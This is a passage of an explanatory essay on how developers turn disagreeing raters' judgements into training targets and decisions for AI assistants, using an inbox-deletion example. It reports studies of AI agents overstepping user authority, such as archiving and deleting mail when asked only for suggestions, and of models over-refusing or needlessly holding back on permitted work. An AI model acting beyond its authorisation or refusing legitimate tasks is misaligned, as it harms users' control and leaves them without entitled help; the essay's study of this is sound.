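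A small set of reward models can come fairly close. In the ideal case, a developer chooses k raters at random and builds a reward model for each that copies their preferences perfectly. If a share p of the population prefers deletion in a given case, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). With 25 reward models this is at most 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points or less. Real developers can't copy raters perfectly, because they see only some of each person's comparisons. Halpern and colleagues therefore train the first reward model on the raters' shares and each later one on the errors that remain, adjusting the weights as they go.

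They tested this on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, three with human raters and one with other reward models as raters. Two to four reward models were enough to get a lower error than any single model that always picks the majority's choice. On a 6 to 4 split, such a model has a squared error of at least 0.4², or 0.16. This is fairly easy to beat, since a single Bradley–Terry model that outputs a probability of 0.6 would have no error. The comparison better reflects what happens later, when training with a weak penalty turns a small difference in scores into near-certain behaviour.

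The developer can then use each reward model to train a separate assistant. One assistant might always ask before permanently deleting something and another might never ask, and a user could choose between them. The developer could also show the user both approaches, or pick an assistant at random according to the weight assigned to each reward model. Random choice would bring back the problem of the behaviour varying by chance because raters disagreed. Halpern and colleagues suggest it mainly for creative work, and they caution that mirroring the population may be inappropriate on highly contested issues.

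The method doesn't require a record of which rater gave which answer, but the overall shares don't show which judgements go together. If 40% of raters object to an assistant deleting newsletters and 40% object to it making small purchases, these could be the same people or largely different people. A calibrated set might therefore include a generally cautious reward model that represents nobody, or split a group of consistently cautious users between two models. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many different populations could produce the same shares. A developer who has kept each rater's answers together can check whether the same people raised both objections.

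### What pooled comparisons add up to

The calculations so far have mostly involved two actions. With three or more, a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons may not even favour the action that most raters prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, given enough comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, such a model ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others:

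Borda count of a = average, over the other options b, of P(a preferred to b)

Suppose the inbox raters can also choose archiving. The six who accepted deletion rank the actions as delete, archive, ask. The four who objected rank them as archive, ask, delete.

| Action | Share preferring it to deletion | Share preferring it to archiving | Share preferring it to asking | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
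| Delete | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Archive | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Ask | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Archiving gets the highest score, although six in ten raters rank deletion first. That may be a good compromise here, because every rater ranks archiving first or second. But the result depends on which actions the developer included. If the developer had left out "ask", which no rater ranked first, deletion would have beaten archiving by 0.6 to 0.4.

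The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the six pretended to like archiving least, its count would fall to 0.4, the count for asking would rise to 0.5, and deletion would win with 0.6. Paid raters with no stake in the result have little reason to do this, but users who know that their feedback shapes an assistant might do it.

Soft labels, like votes, record how many people object but not how much those people would lose. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off customers, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which slightly pleases most users and seriously harms those who need the money. The researchers prove that no method can always recover people's average benefit from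 comparisons alone, however many it has, and this limit applies to soft labels too.

Their proposed improvement, distributional preference learning, is a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one. Permanent deletion might have a wide range because raters disagree about it, while archiving has a narrow one. The researchers tested whether the method could detect disagreement that nobody had labelled. They used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two responses and others the less harmful, and they left out which criterion each comparison used. In one version of the method, the response accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77% after training on the harmlessness comparisons alone, and 53% after training on both. The drop showed that something missing from the data was influencing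 the raters.

The range of scores could also make the system safer. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so for 25% of the prompts. Another version of the new method did so for 32% when the researchers used its average scores, but for only 13% when they used a score near the bottom of each range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66% with either score, slightly below the ordinary model's 68%. These models are now old, and the disagreement came from two sets of instructions. That may be easier to detect than disagreement among people who all answered the same question, as the weaker results of Zhang and colleagues' similar models suggest.

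### Whose distribution the model matches

Each of these methods reproduces the shares in the developer's data, so it also reproduces any imbalance in who supplied the data. The customers in the Pell Grant example were a poor sample of the students who needed advice. OpinionQA records the views of Americans, so a model that matches them closely could be badly wrong about people elsewhere.

The same raters can even support opposite conclusions. Suppose 80% of a large panel are experienced users of AI assistants and 20% are new to them. Of the experienced users, 30% think the assistant should have asked before deleting the newsletters, compared with 80% of the newcomers. The soft label is

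0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40

If half of the assistant's actual users are newcomers, the share who see the norm is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

No rater has changed their answer, but the minority view is now the majority view. A model that predicts 0.40 fits its training data perfectly, but its prediction is wrong for its users.

A developer who has recorded which raters were newcomers can correct the label by giving newcomers' answers more weight, or can train the model to predict each group's answers separately. But the developer still has to choose whether the label should represent current users, the general public, or the people whose mail is most at risk, because the data don't determine the answer. A soft label such as 0.40 can make that choice look like a measurement.

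## Deferring to the most cautious reading

A soft label of 0.4 records that 40% of raters saw a norm in the inbox case, but it leaves open what the assistant should do. A developer who adopts the most cautious reading sides with the raters who saw one. In the simplest version, one rater is enough, so the case is labelled "norm" even if the other nine on a panel of ten see none. A developer can instead require a minimum share of raters to see a norm, such as 30%. Another version uses a score for each group of raters instead of labels, and trains the assistant to make the lowest group's score as high as possible.

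### Why favour the objectors

If an assistant asks a needless question before deleting newsletters, it can still delete them a minute later, but it can't recover them once it has permanently deleted them. If the developer doesn't know which raters are right, it makes sense to prefer the mistake that keeps both options open. A breach may also lead the user to stop trusting the assistant with the account and so lose its help with every later task, whereas a delay affects only one.

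The raters who object may also be the people who would be harmed. *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification* (Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu, 2025) repeats an example from Fleisig and colleagues in which seven people rate the statement "women should just stay in the kitchen". Four men find it inoffensive, while one man and both women find it offensive, so the majority label is "not offensive". *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that developers should preserve minority groups' preferences during training, because fixes made after deployment treat only the symptoms.

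This is a good argument for listening to the people affected, but they aren't always the ones who object. The raters in the inbox case don't know the user, and a rater who objects may never have kept a newsletter.

### Why one rater is too few

If a share p of the population sees a norm, the probability that at least one of n randomly chosen raters reports it is

P(label is "norm") = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

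If only 5% of people see a norm, the chance that at least one rater flags it is 23% with five raters and 64% with twenty. Opinion is the same in both cases, so the label depends largely on how many raters the developer hired. In the inbox population, where 40% see a norm, at least one of five raters would flag the case 92% of the time. The table compares the one-rater rule with a rule that requires at least 30% of the panel to flag the case.

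| Raters | 5% see a norm: one-rater rule | 5% see a norm: 30% threshold | 40% see a norm: one-rater rule | 40% see a norm: 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2% | 92% | 66% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 99% | 83% |
| 20 | 64% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 87% |

Under the one-rater rule, an extra rater can change a label from "no norm" to "norm" but not the reverse. Adding raters therefore only makes "norm" more likely, whereas it normally makes an estimate more accurate. A developer who saves money by adding raters only to disputed cases would add norms to those cases.

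Careless raters cause the same problem. If none of ten raters sees a norm but each independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, at least one will report a norm in 65% of cases. A hostile rater could make an assistant useless by objecting to everything. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions taking the median of several estimates of people's preferences as a defence against raters who manipulate their labels. One extreme rater can't move a median far, whereas the one-rater rule always follows the most extreme answer.

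### Requiring a minority

Requiring a minimum share of raters to report a norm fixes most of this. If each of ten raters has a 10% chance of reporting a norm by mistake, a 30% threshold, which requires three reports instead of one, cuts the false alarm rate from 65% to 7%. As the panel grows, the label also becomes a more reliable measure of whether more than 30% of the population sees the norm. When the share is close to 30%, the label still depends largely on chance unless the panel is very large.

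The threshold has to suit the size of the panel. With five raters, a 20% threshold is the same as the one-rater rule, because each rater is 20% of the panel.

Choosing a threshold also means deciding which minorities to ignore. If 15% of users depend on their old newsletters and all of them object to deletion, a 30% threshold protects them no better than a majority vote would, while a norm that 35% of people hold only weakly would meet the threshold. Any threshold also implies a judgment about how much worse it is to overreach than to ask needlessly, so the developer can calculate the threshold from the harm each mistake does instead of picking a round number. That harm differs between permanent deletion and archiving, so a single threshold for every action is hard to defend.

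Developers can also put off the choice by keeping several grades of label. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset for judging the safety of images and text, used three AI models to judge each request and response. The judges often disagreed, so the researchers sorted the patterns of answers into five levels, from "safe core" to "unsafe core", and reserved the two ends for unanimous verdicts. When they checked the levels against labelled data, the share of unsafe items rose with each level. An objection from only some of the judges was therefore evidence of a problem, but weaker evidence than a unanimous objection, and the one-rater rule ignores that difference.

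### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the cautious idea to groups. They first proved that an assistant trained on a single reward model must fall short of what is best for a group, and that the shortfall grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more unusual. Their alternative borrows the egalitarian principle that a society should do as well as it can by its worst-off members. The assistant maximises

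min over groups u of (average score from group u's reward model) − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where the second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training has three steps.

1. The developer sorts raters into groups by their answers. Software assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains that person's comparisons, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
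2. The assistant produces responses, every group's reward model scores them, and the developer finds the group with the lowest average.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the assistant towards what that group prefers. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat, and a different group may now have the lowest score.

In a small test, the researchers trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were too long for the minority when trained with a single reward model, but its reviews were both positive and short when trained with the new method.

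A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an openly available model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters and judging the results. When majority raters outnumbered minority raters ten to one, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An assistant trained on that reward model beat the original model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. The MaxMin assistant beat the original model in 58% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 60% by the minority's.

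That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the MaxMin assistant seems to have learned from two groups of equal size. A single reward model trained on equal groups led to 56% and 52%, so the minority's gain from the method itself is closer to eight points than fifteen. The gain was two or three points on two other pairs of preferences, which is too small to mean much with only 50 test prompts.

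*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) later repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of roughly 20% before that group did about as well as the majority. The method learns each group's preferences only from that group's own data, so it has the least data on the people it is meant to protect. In a related test, the minority's average score was 0.67 when it supplied 20% of the data and 0.59 when it supplied 1%. An assistant trained with perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences scored 0.81.

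The proposed solution is to learn what the groups have in common from everyone's data, and only their differences from each group's own data. This raised the score from 0.59 to 0.69 when the minority supplied 1% of the data. On school mathematics problems, where the minority wanted fuller explanations, it also helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but the original method did slightly better at 15% and 20%.

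A film review can be both positive and short, so the two groups' wishes in that experiment were compatible. In the mathematics test they conflicted, because the majority wanted short answers. The inbox raters' wishes conflict too. Suppose their reward models give these scores:

| Group | Delete | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Six who accept deletion | 1 | 0.6 |
| Four who object | 0 | 1 |

If the assistant must always do the same thing, it should ask, because the lowest score is then 0.6 instead of 0. Group sizes don't matter, so the answer would be the same if 99 people accepted deletion and one objected. But MaxMin-RLHF trains probabilities, so the assistant can ask some of the time and delete the rest. Without the KL penalty, the best solution is to delete 29% of the time, which gives both groups an average of 0.71. Deleting some people's newsletters at random raises the average for the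 six who find the question annoying, who would be the worst-off group if the assistant always asked.

Raters' comparisons can't show which group is worse off, because under the Bradley–Terry formula only differences between scores affect the predicted choices. Adding 1 to both of the objectors' scores changes nothing about what they prefer. But with scores of 1 and 2, they are never worse off than the other group, and the best solution is then to delete every time. The developer therefore has to decide where each group's scale starts, for example by measuring how much each group gains over the starting model.

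Protecting the worst-off can also be expensive for everyone else. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives an example in which one assistant scores Δ higher than another on most preferences but Δ lower on a small share ε of them, which were already the worst served. Its average advantage is

(1 − ε)Δ − εΔ = (1 − 2ε)Δ

If ε is 5%, choosing the other assistant to improve the worst case lowers the average by 0.9Δ. Optimizing the average can allow almost any harm to a group if it is small enough, while optimizing the worst case can allow almost any loss to everyone else as long as they stay better off than the worst-off.

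### When holding back breaks a norm

A developer can defer to the cautious answer only if it is clear which answer that is. It seems obvious for permanent deletion, but people also expect each other to warn of danger or finish an urgent job, and doing nothing can break those norms.

Oesterling and colleagues propose starting with the safety rules fitted to the majority's labels and adding every rule found only in an underrepresented group, so that a response counts as unsafe if any group would flag it. They treat safety as one-sided, so their rules can only make a response less safe. That is reasonable for offensive text, though the combined rules would also include some mistakes if enough raters in a group had misread the task. But the method can't represent a disagreement in which one group objects to an assistant giving a warning and another objects to it staying silent, because the combined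 rules would count both responses as unsafe.

*Before You Continue* (2026) tests conversational assistants on safety problems that depend on timing, where the assistant fails if it carries on as if nothing were wrong. It also counts false alarms on control cases with the problem removed. A human annotator checked 144 labels and agreed with about 85% of them, but agreement was weakest on the controls. The annotator thought 11 replies labeled as not raising the removed problem had raised it, so the number of false alarms is open to dispute.

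Suppose a user writes "clear out my inbox" just before boarding an overnight flight. The mailbox is nearly full, and archiving doesn't free any space. By midnight the provider will start rejecting new messages, including a contract the user is expecting. One rater says anyone would have known to ask before permanently deleting newsletters, while another says anyone would have known to make room before midnight.

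| Action | "Ask before permanent deletion" | "Make room before midnight" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the newsletters now | Broken | Kept |
| Ask, and wait until the user lands | Kept | Broken |
| Save copies on the user's laptop, then delete | Kept | Kept |

Under the one-rater rule, both norms count, so the assistant may neither delete nor wait. Saving copies avoids the conflict, unless a third rater objects to an assistant copying private mail without permission. A big enough panel will rule out every action. If each of the three actions offends 5% of people, all three will draw objections from a panel of 100 at least 98% of the time.

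A minority threshold makes such deadlocks rarer but can't prevent them, since 40% of people might object to deleting and another 40% to waiting. The developer then has to compare the harms, not just count the objectors. Waiting may be better here, because the sender can probably send the contract again but nobody can restore the newsletters. If the message were an offer that expired at midnight, deleting might be better. The developer should at least ask raters about every available action, including doing nothing, so that the data show when every option breaks somebody's norm.

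### What cautious labels cost

No published experiment seems to train a model on unstated norms using labels set by a single rater or a minority of raters. The closest experiment is on hate speech. Dehghan and colleagues compared several ways of merging raters' labels for 11,021 Turkish tweets, including taking the most sensitive label, the most lenient, and the average. They tested the resulting models on tweets where all raters or a clear majority agreed, so the tests measure how well each method recovers the common view, but not whether the most sensitive labels serve people who disagree with it.

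Wich and colleagues separated raters who tended to see abuse from raters who tended not to. A model trained on the more lenient raters' labels scored 87.5% on those raters' test set and 64.5% on the stricter raters' set.

Some products already let the user choose how to treat doubtful cases. Qwen3Guard, a family of models that checks text for safety, can label a text "controversial", which a strict mode counts as unsafe and a loose mode counts as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Neither mode was better on every benchmark. On some, the strict mode of one version scored more than 30 points higher on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The people who labelled the benchmarks probably had different standards for what counts as unsafe, so a cautious setting that suits one group of raters may not suit another.

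Most other evidence is about over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it looks dangerous. These studies measure overcaution in finished models but don't show that cautious labels caused it. *SSP-Bench* (2026) does suggest a trade-off, because models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless requests near the boundary more often (rank correlation of 0.84).

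Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the requests. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 prompts from a set of 16,000 that look harmful but are harmless. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88%. These models are now old, and the set included only prompts that at least one model had refused, so high refusal rates were almost guaranteed. Refusals are much rarer on ordinary requests. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three openly available models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 real prompts from WildChat, some of which may have deserved a refusal.

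*BioTIER* (2026) found the same contrast in biology. Most of its 52 models answered more than 98% of harmless questions, and nearly all the exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. For two of those, most of the refused questions were close to the boundary with dangerous topics. If this pattern carries over to norms, models will be overcautious mainly in the cases that divide raters, and an average over all requests will hide it.

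Evidence about actions is closer to the inbox case. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) contains 106 workplace scenarios in which an agent is about to act. A model sees the request, the proposed action and the available evidence, and decides whether to proceed or hold, with asking a question counted as holding. The correct answer is to proceed in 56 scenarios, often because signed evidence has resolved an apparent risk, and to hold in the other 50.

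Across 30 combinations of models and reasoning settings, the models wrongly held back 28.1% of the time and wrongly went ahead 1.0% of the time. The models had instructions to ask only when the risk was material. In one scenario, an agent was about to raise a customer's credit limit after the required fairness checks were complete and signed, and all 30 combinations held back, to the customer's detriment.

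These rates also depend on whose labels are used. Serdar and Mertayak wrote the answer key, and the majority label from a separate panel of three raters matched it on 87.7% of scenarios. Scored against those majority labels, the models wrongly held back 41.1% of the time and wrongly went ahead 0.36% of the time. The scenarios that called for action may also have been harder than the others. In addition, the models only read descriptions and did not carry out tasks.

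Models are sometimes not cautious enough. Serdar and Mertayak cite UnderSpecBench, a test in which coding agents given incomplete instructions overstepped at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of runs. "Clear out my inbox" is more like those instructions than a request backed by signed evidence. More cautious labels might therefore help when an agent has to guess what the user wants, but do harm when it already has permission.

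Needless questions also add up. Suppose a task involves twenty small choices, and 5% of people see a norm in each. The average user would see a norm in only one of them, but an assistant trained on labels that record a norm whenever at least one of twenty raters sees it would stop to ask at about 13 of them. Users may respond by approving everything without reading it. According to Serdar and Mertayak, Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests. The company has since added a classifier that makes some of these decisions for the user, partly to reduce what it calls approval fatigue.

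## Deciding whether to act, ask or hold back

Training on majority labels or cautious labels fixes in advance what the assistant will do. If a developer instead trains on the distribution of raters' judgements, the model can estimate how likely it is that a norm applies, and a separate rule can turn that estimate into an action. The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

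### Comparing the costs

Let q be the probability that the norm applies, V the cost of breaching it, M the cost of holding back needlessly, and A the cost of asking. Suppose for now that acting does no harm if there is no norm, that holding back does no harm if there is one, and that the user always answers questions carefully. The expected costs are then:

- **Act:** qV
- **Hold back:** (1 − q)M
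- **Ask:** A

Holding back beats acting when

(1 − q)M < qV

Adding qM to both sides gives M < q(V + M), so the condition is

q > M / (V + M)

Only the ratios between the losses matter, so we can set M, the loss from a needless delay, to 1 and measure the other losses against it. In the table, q is 0.4, the share of inbox raters who saw a norm.

| V, if M = 1 | Hold back if q exceeds | Cost of deleting | Cost of leaving the mail | Asking is best if A is below |
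|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 400 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, deleting does less expected harm than leaving the mail alone, so the rule agrees with the majority. If a breach is ten times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold drops to 0.09 and the assistant shouldn't delete. As breaches get worse relative to delays, the threshold approaches zero and the rule approaches the most cautious reading.

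Asking is best when the assistant is unsure. With V = 10, M = 1 and A = 0.2, asking has a lower expected loss than acting if q is above 2% (A/V), and a lower expected loss than holding back if q is below 80% (1 − A/M).

The assumption that holding back causes no loss when the norm applies fits the inbox example poorly. The disputed norm is that the assistant should ask before permanent deletion, and a user who expects to be asked may still want the newsletters gone. Leaving them alone then causes some loss H even if the norm applies, so the expected loss from holding back is (1 − q)M + qH. If H is 0.5, this rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and asking becomes worthwhile whenever the loss from asking is below 0.8. In the earlier example of a mailbox that would start rejecting messages at midnight, H could even exceed V, and acting would then always have a lower expected loss than waiting.

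### What the other targets assume about costs

If we treat the raters' share as q, each labelling rule implies how bad a breach is relative to a needless delay. A majority label implies that the two are about equally bad. A rule that needs 30% of a ten-person panel implies that a breach is between 2.3 and 4 times as bad.

Under the one-rater rule, a share of 1/n is enough to stop the assistant. This matches the cost rule only if the threshold is below 1/n, which means V > (n − 1)M. With five raters, a breach must be more than four times as bad as a delay, and with twenty, more than 19 times as bad. Hiring fifteen more raters therefore raises the implied harm of a lost newsletter relative to a delay, even though the developer has learned nothing new about that harm.

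The developer can derive any of these labels from the raters' shares, and keeping the shares also makes it easier to adapt when the consequences of a mistake change. If the mail provider started storing deleted messages for 30 days, V would fall, and the developer could update that one number instead of relabelling the data and retraining the model. This depends on the model predicting the shares accurately in new cases, which is the purpose of training on soft labels.

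### Why the share of raters is not automatically q

If V measures the harm to the user, q should be the chance that the user minds the deletion. Five of the ten people in the invented panel would have minded it themselves, so 0.5 is a better starting point than 0.4, which came from raters who said that the request obviously implied a question. Whether anyone would have known to ask matters more for deciding how much to blame the assistant.

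Sampling error matters less when the stakes are high. If four of ten raters see a norm, the share of the population that sees it could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold of 0.5 lies inside that range, so the panel is too small to settle whether to act or hold back. With V = 10, the threshold is 0.09, which is below the whole range, so deletion is the wrong choice anywhere in it.

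Even a perfect estimate of how many people would mind an action can't establish whether a particular user would. Someone who has carefully filed old newsletters into folders is more likely to mind an assistant deleting them than someone who empties the bin every week, and the assistant can often see which kind of user it is working for.

People also differ in how much they would lose. Suppose three of the four objectors would each lose 1, and the fourth, who needs the newsletters for work, would lose 37. Their average loss is 10, so a V of 10 gives the right total. To learn that average, the developer has to ask raters how bad the loss would be, as well as whether they would object.

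People will disagree about that, though they may not need to agree on an exact figure. Rearranging the condition shows that holding back beats acting when

V / M > (1 − q) / q

At q = 0.4, the right-hand side is 1.5, so a rater who considers permanent deletion twice as bad as a needless delay and one who considers it a thousand times as bad can both accept that the assistant shouldn't delete. At q = 0.05, the right-hand side is 19, so a rater who puts the ratio at 5 and one who puts it at 50 will disagree about whether the assistant should delete. Disagreements about how bad each mistake is therefore matter most when few people see the norm but some of them think a breach would be serious.

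It also matters who sets these numbers. A company may get bad publicity from one deleted inbox but never hear about thousands of small interruptions, which gives it a reason to overstate V. A company that advertises how much its agent can do unaided has a reason to understate it.

### How often agents exceed their authority

V may include more than the loss of useful mail. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) imagine a user called Emily who asks an agent to suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions but has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. Emily has lost nothing important, but they argue that the agent has still wronged her, because acting within the authority she gave is the most basic part of acting on her behalf. On this view, V is above zero even for worthless newsletters.

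To measure such failures, they built AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Each of its 286 tasks has an instruction, a description of success and a list of actions the user has not authorised. The test environment lets the agent take those actions, but the agent can always finish the job without them. The researchers ran every task on four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software through which a model uses tools), for a total of 6,864 runs.

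The agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness. Completing the task did not mean an agent had done only what was authorised, since 19.1% of the completed runs included an unauthorised action. More reasoning hardly changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

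Agents that followed the cost rule would overstep less when the harm was greater. The benchmark has 91 pairs of tasks that differ in whether the unauthorised action directly causes a safety or privacy harm. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs where it caused such harm and 20.8% of runs where it did not, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when the action would cause harm. The models may have missed the harm or misjudged their authority, but there is little sign in these results that they weighed V.

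AuthorizationBench fixes in advance which actions are out of bounds, so it doesn't measure how agents handle disagreements over what is allowed. One such disagreement did appear when a person checked 100 of the AI judge's verdicts. A user had asked an AI agent to send some show dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person considered this overreach, but the AI judge did not.

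### Whether asking prevents overreach

The agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the rest. The odds of overstepping were 40% lower in runs where the agents consulted the user, after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

This association doesn't prove that asking helps. The agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked mostly where the limits of the task were easy to notice. They might have respected those limits without asking. The adjustment accounts for differences between ten broad areas, such as travel and finance, but tasks within an area can differ just as much.

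The order of events makes the figures harder to interpret. In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and asked the user a question. In 214 of these, every question came after the first unauthorised action, too late to prevent it. If we counted only questions that came before any overreach, the gap would widen to about 5% against 25%. But that comparison would be biased in favour of asking, because an agent that oversteps at once has almost no time to ask first, whereas one that never oversteps has the whole run to do so.

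The size of the gap also depended on the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash rarely asked, but when it did, it overstepped in only 3 of 143 runs (2.1%), compared with 21% of its other runs. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort overstepped at nearly the same rate whether it asked (15.3%) or not (16.8%).

Finally, the "user" was another language model with a nearly fixed script. It answered whenever the agent contacted it and was instructed to refuse every proposal that went beyond the task. Real users are sometimes unavailable, and they sometimes approve proposals without reading them. Zhang and colleagues therefore want studies with real users before anyone treats the difference as a benefit of asking. A direct test would run the same agents on the same tasks and require them to ask before the risky step in a random half of the runs.

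### Approval by habit

Asking interrupts the user and may stall the job until they reply. It also protects users only if they read the question. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review the actions, and some wrote their own rules in advance. The self-written rules blocked the least overreach. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreach that took place.

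We can add this to the cost rule. Let h be the share of users who would mind the deletion but approve it out of habit. They lose the newsletters despite the question, so the expected cost of asking becomes

A + hqV

With V = 10, q = 0.4 and A = 0.1, asking has an expected loss of 2.1 if half of those users approve by habit (h = 0.5). The expected loss is 4 for deleting without asking and 0.6 for leaving the mail alone. Asking is the best of the three only if h is below one in eight. This calculation slightly overstates the loss from asking, since a user who approved the deletion can't complain that nobody consulted them.

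Each needless question probably makes the user less likely to read the next one, so the loss from asking includes the harm to later questions. The assistant can reduce this loss by combining questions. Take the earlier task with twenty small choices, each with a 5% chance of breaching a norm, and suppose that a breach is a loss of 2 and a question is a loss of 0.3. Acting on one choice without asking has an expected loss of 0.1, so a question about that choice alone isn't worth asking. But acting on all twenty has an expected loss of 2, so one question covering the whole list would be worth asking even if it took three times as long to answer.

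Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. For a deletion, the checkpoint has to come before the step that can't be undone.

Habitual approval also contaminates training data. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. How closely they checked an agent's actions depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers conclude that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. A developer who used approvals as "no norm" labels could therefore train an assistant on responses from people who had stopped reading the permission requests.

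It can also be unclear how much a user is refusing. A user who clicks "no" to permanently deleting newsletters may be happy for the assistant to archive them, or may want it to leave the mailbox alone. The researchers recommend letting users indicate whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

### Reversible steps and reports

Often the assistant can avoid the choice between deleting, waiting and asking. Archiving the newsletters clears the inbox and lets the user get them back. It still has costs. A user who minds has to restore the messages, and a user who wanted them gone has to delete them later. If those costs are 0.5 and 0.3, the expected cost at q = 0.4 is

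0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38

This loss is lower than the loss from leaving the mail alone. It is also lower than the loss from asking, unless that is below 0.38. Archiving reduces the loss from a wrong guess, though it doesn't make the assistant better at guessing what the user wants. Saving copies before deleting, as in the midnight example, does the same.

The assistant could also act first and report afterwards. Reporting a permanent deletion restores nothing, so V stays near 10. If the messages stay in a bin for 30 days, the user can restore them after reading the report. Suppose 80% of the users who mind read the report in time and restoring the messages takes no effort. The average loss falls from 10 to 2, the threshold rises to 0.33, and an assistant with q = 0.4 should still hold back. If 95% read it in time, the loss falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 0.67, so acting has a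 lower expected loss than holding back. Whether to act and report therefore depends on how many users read the reports in time, which a developer can measure.

Neither method gives the assistant permission to act. Emily's agent could have restored every thread it archived, but she had asked only for suggestions. The inbox user did ask for the mail to be moved, so archiving it is at least one way of following that request. Reversible steps work best when people agree that the assistant should act but disagree about how far it should go.

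### What OpenAI tells its models to do

In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents to the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. The principles compare the assistant to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, who may act only with the client's explicit or implicit agreement. The inbox raters disagree about whether the user implicitly agreed to permanent deletion, and four of them think the user did not.

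Under the more detailed version that OpenAI (2025) published that October, the user and the assistant should share an understanding of which goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The assistant may not go beyond this scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. The scope shouldn't be so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial steps, because that could teach people to confirm everything automatically.

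Two of the rules in that version resemble different training targets. Under the first, when a request is ambiguous, the assistant should generally assume that the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want, and it should avoid trivial questions. This is close to following the majority. Under the second, an agent that is unsure of the user's goals should minimise the expected irreversible losses from a misunderstanding. This is nearly the term qV with extra weight on such losses. OpenAI gives no figures for either side of the comparison, so the model has to judge when a loss is serious enough to justify a question.

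One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the inbox case. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the preferred response, the assistant offers to show a list before unsubscribing and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them, then asks whether the user agrees. Starting the bulk deletion immediately counts as a violation.

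This advice is more cautious than most of the invented panel, and the user had explicitly asked for deletion. If only one user in ten would mind, asking is better than acting when A is less than 0.1V, so the advice makes sense if wrongly deleting an email is more than ten times as bad as asking the question. That seems plausible for a mailbox that might have receipts or tickets among the promotions. Asking is harder to defend when the user gives the same instruction every month and always says yes.

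Under the 2025 version, models were also supposed to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflicted. This default is predictable, but inaction is not always safe, for example when a user's mailbox fills up at midnight.

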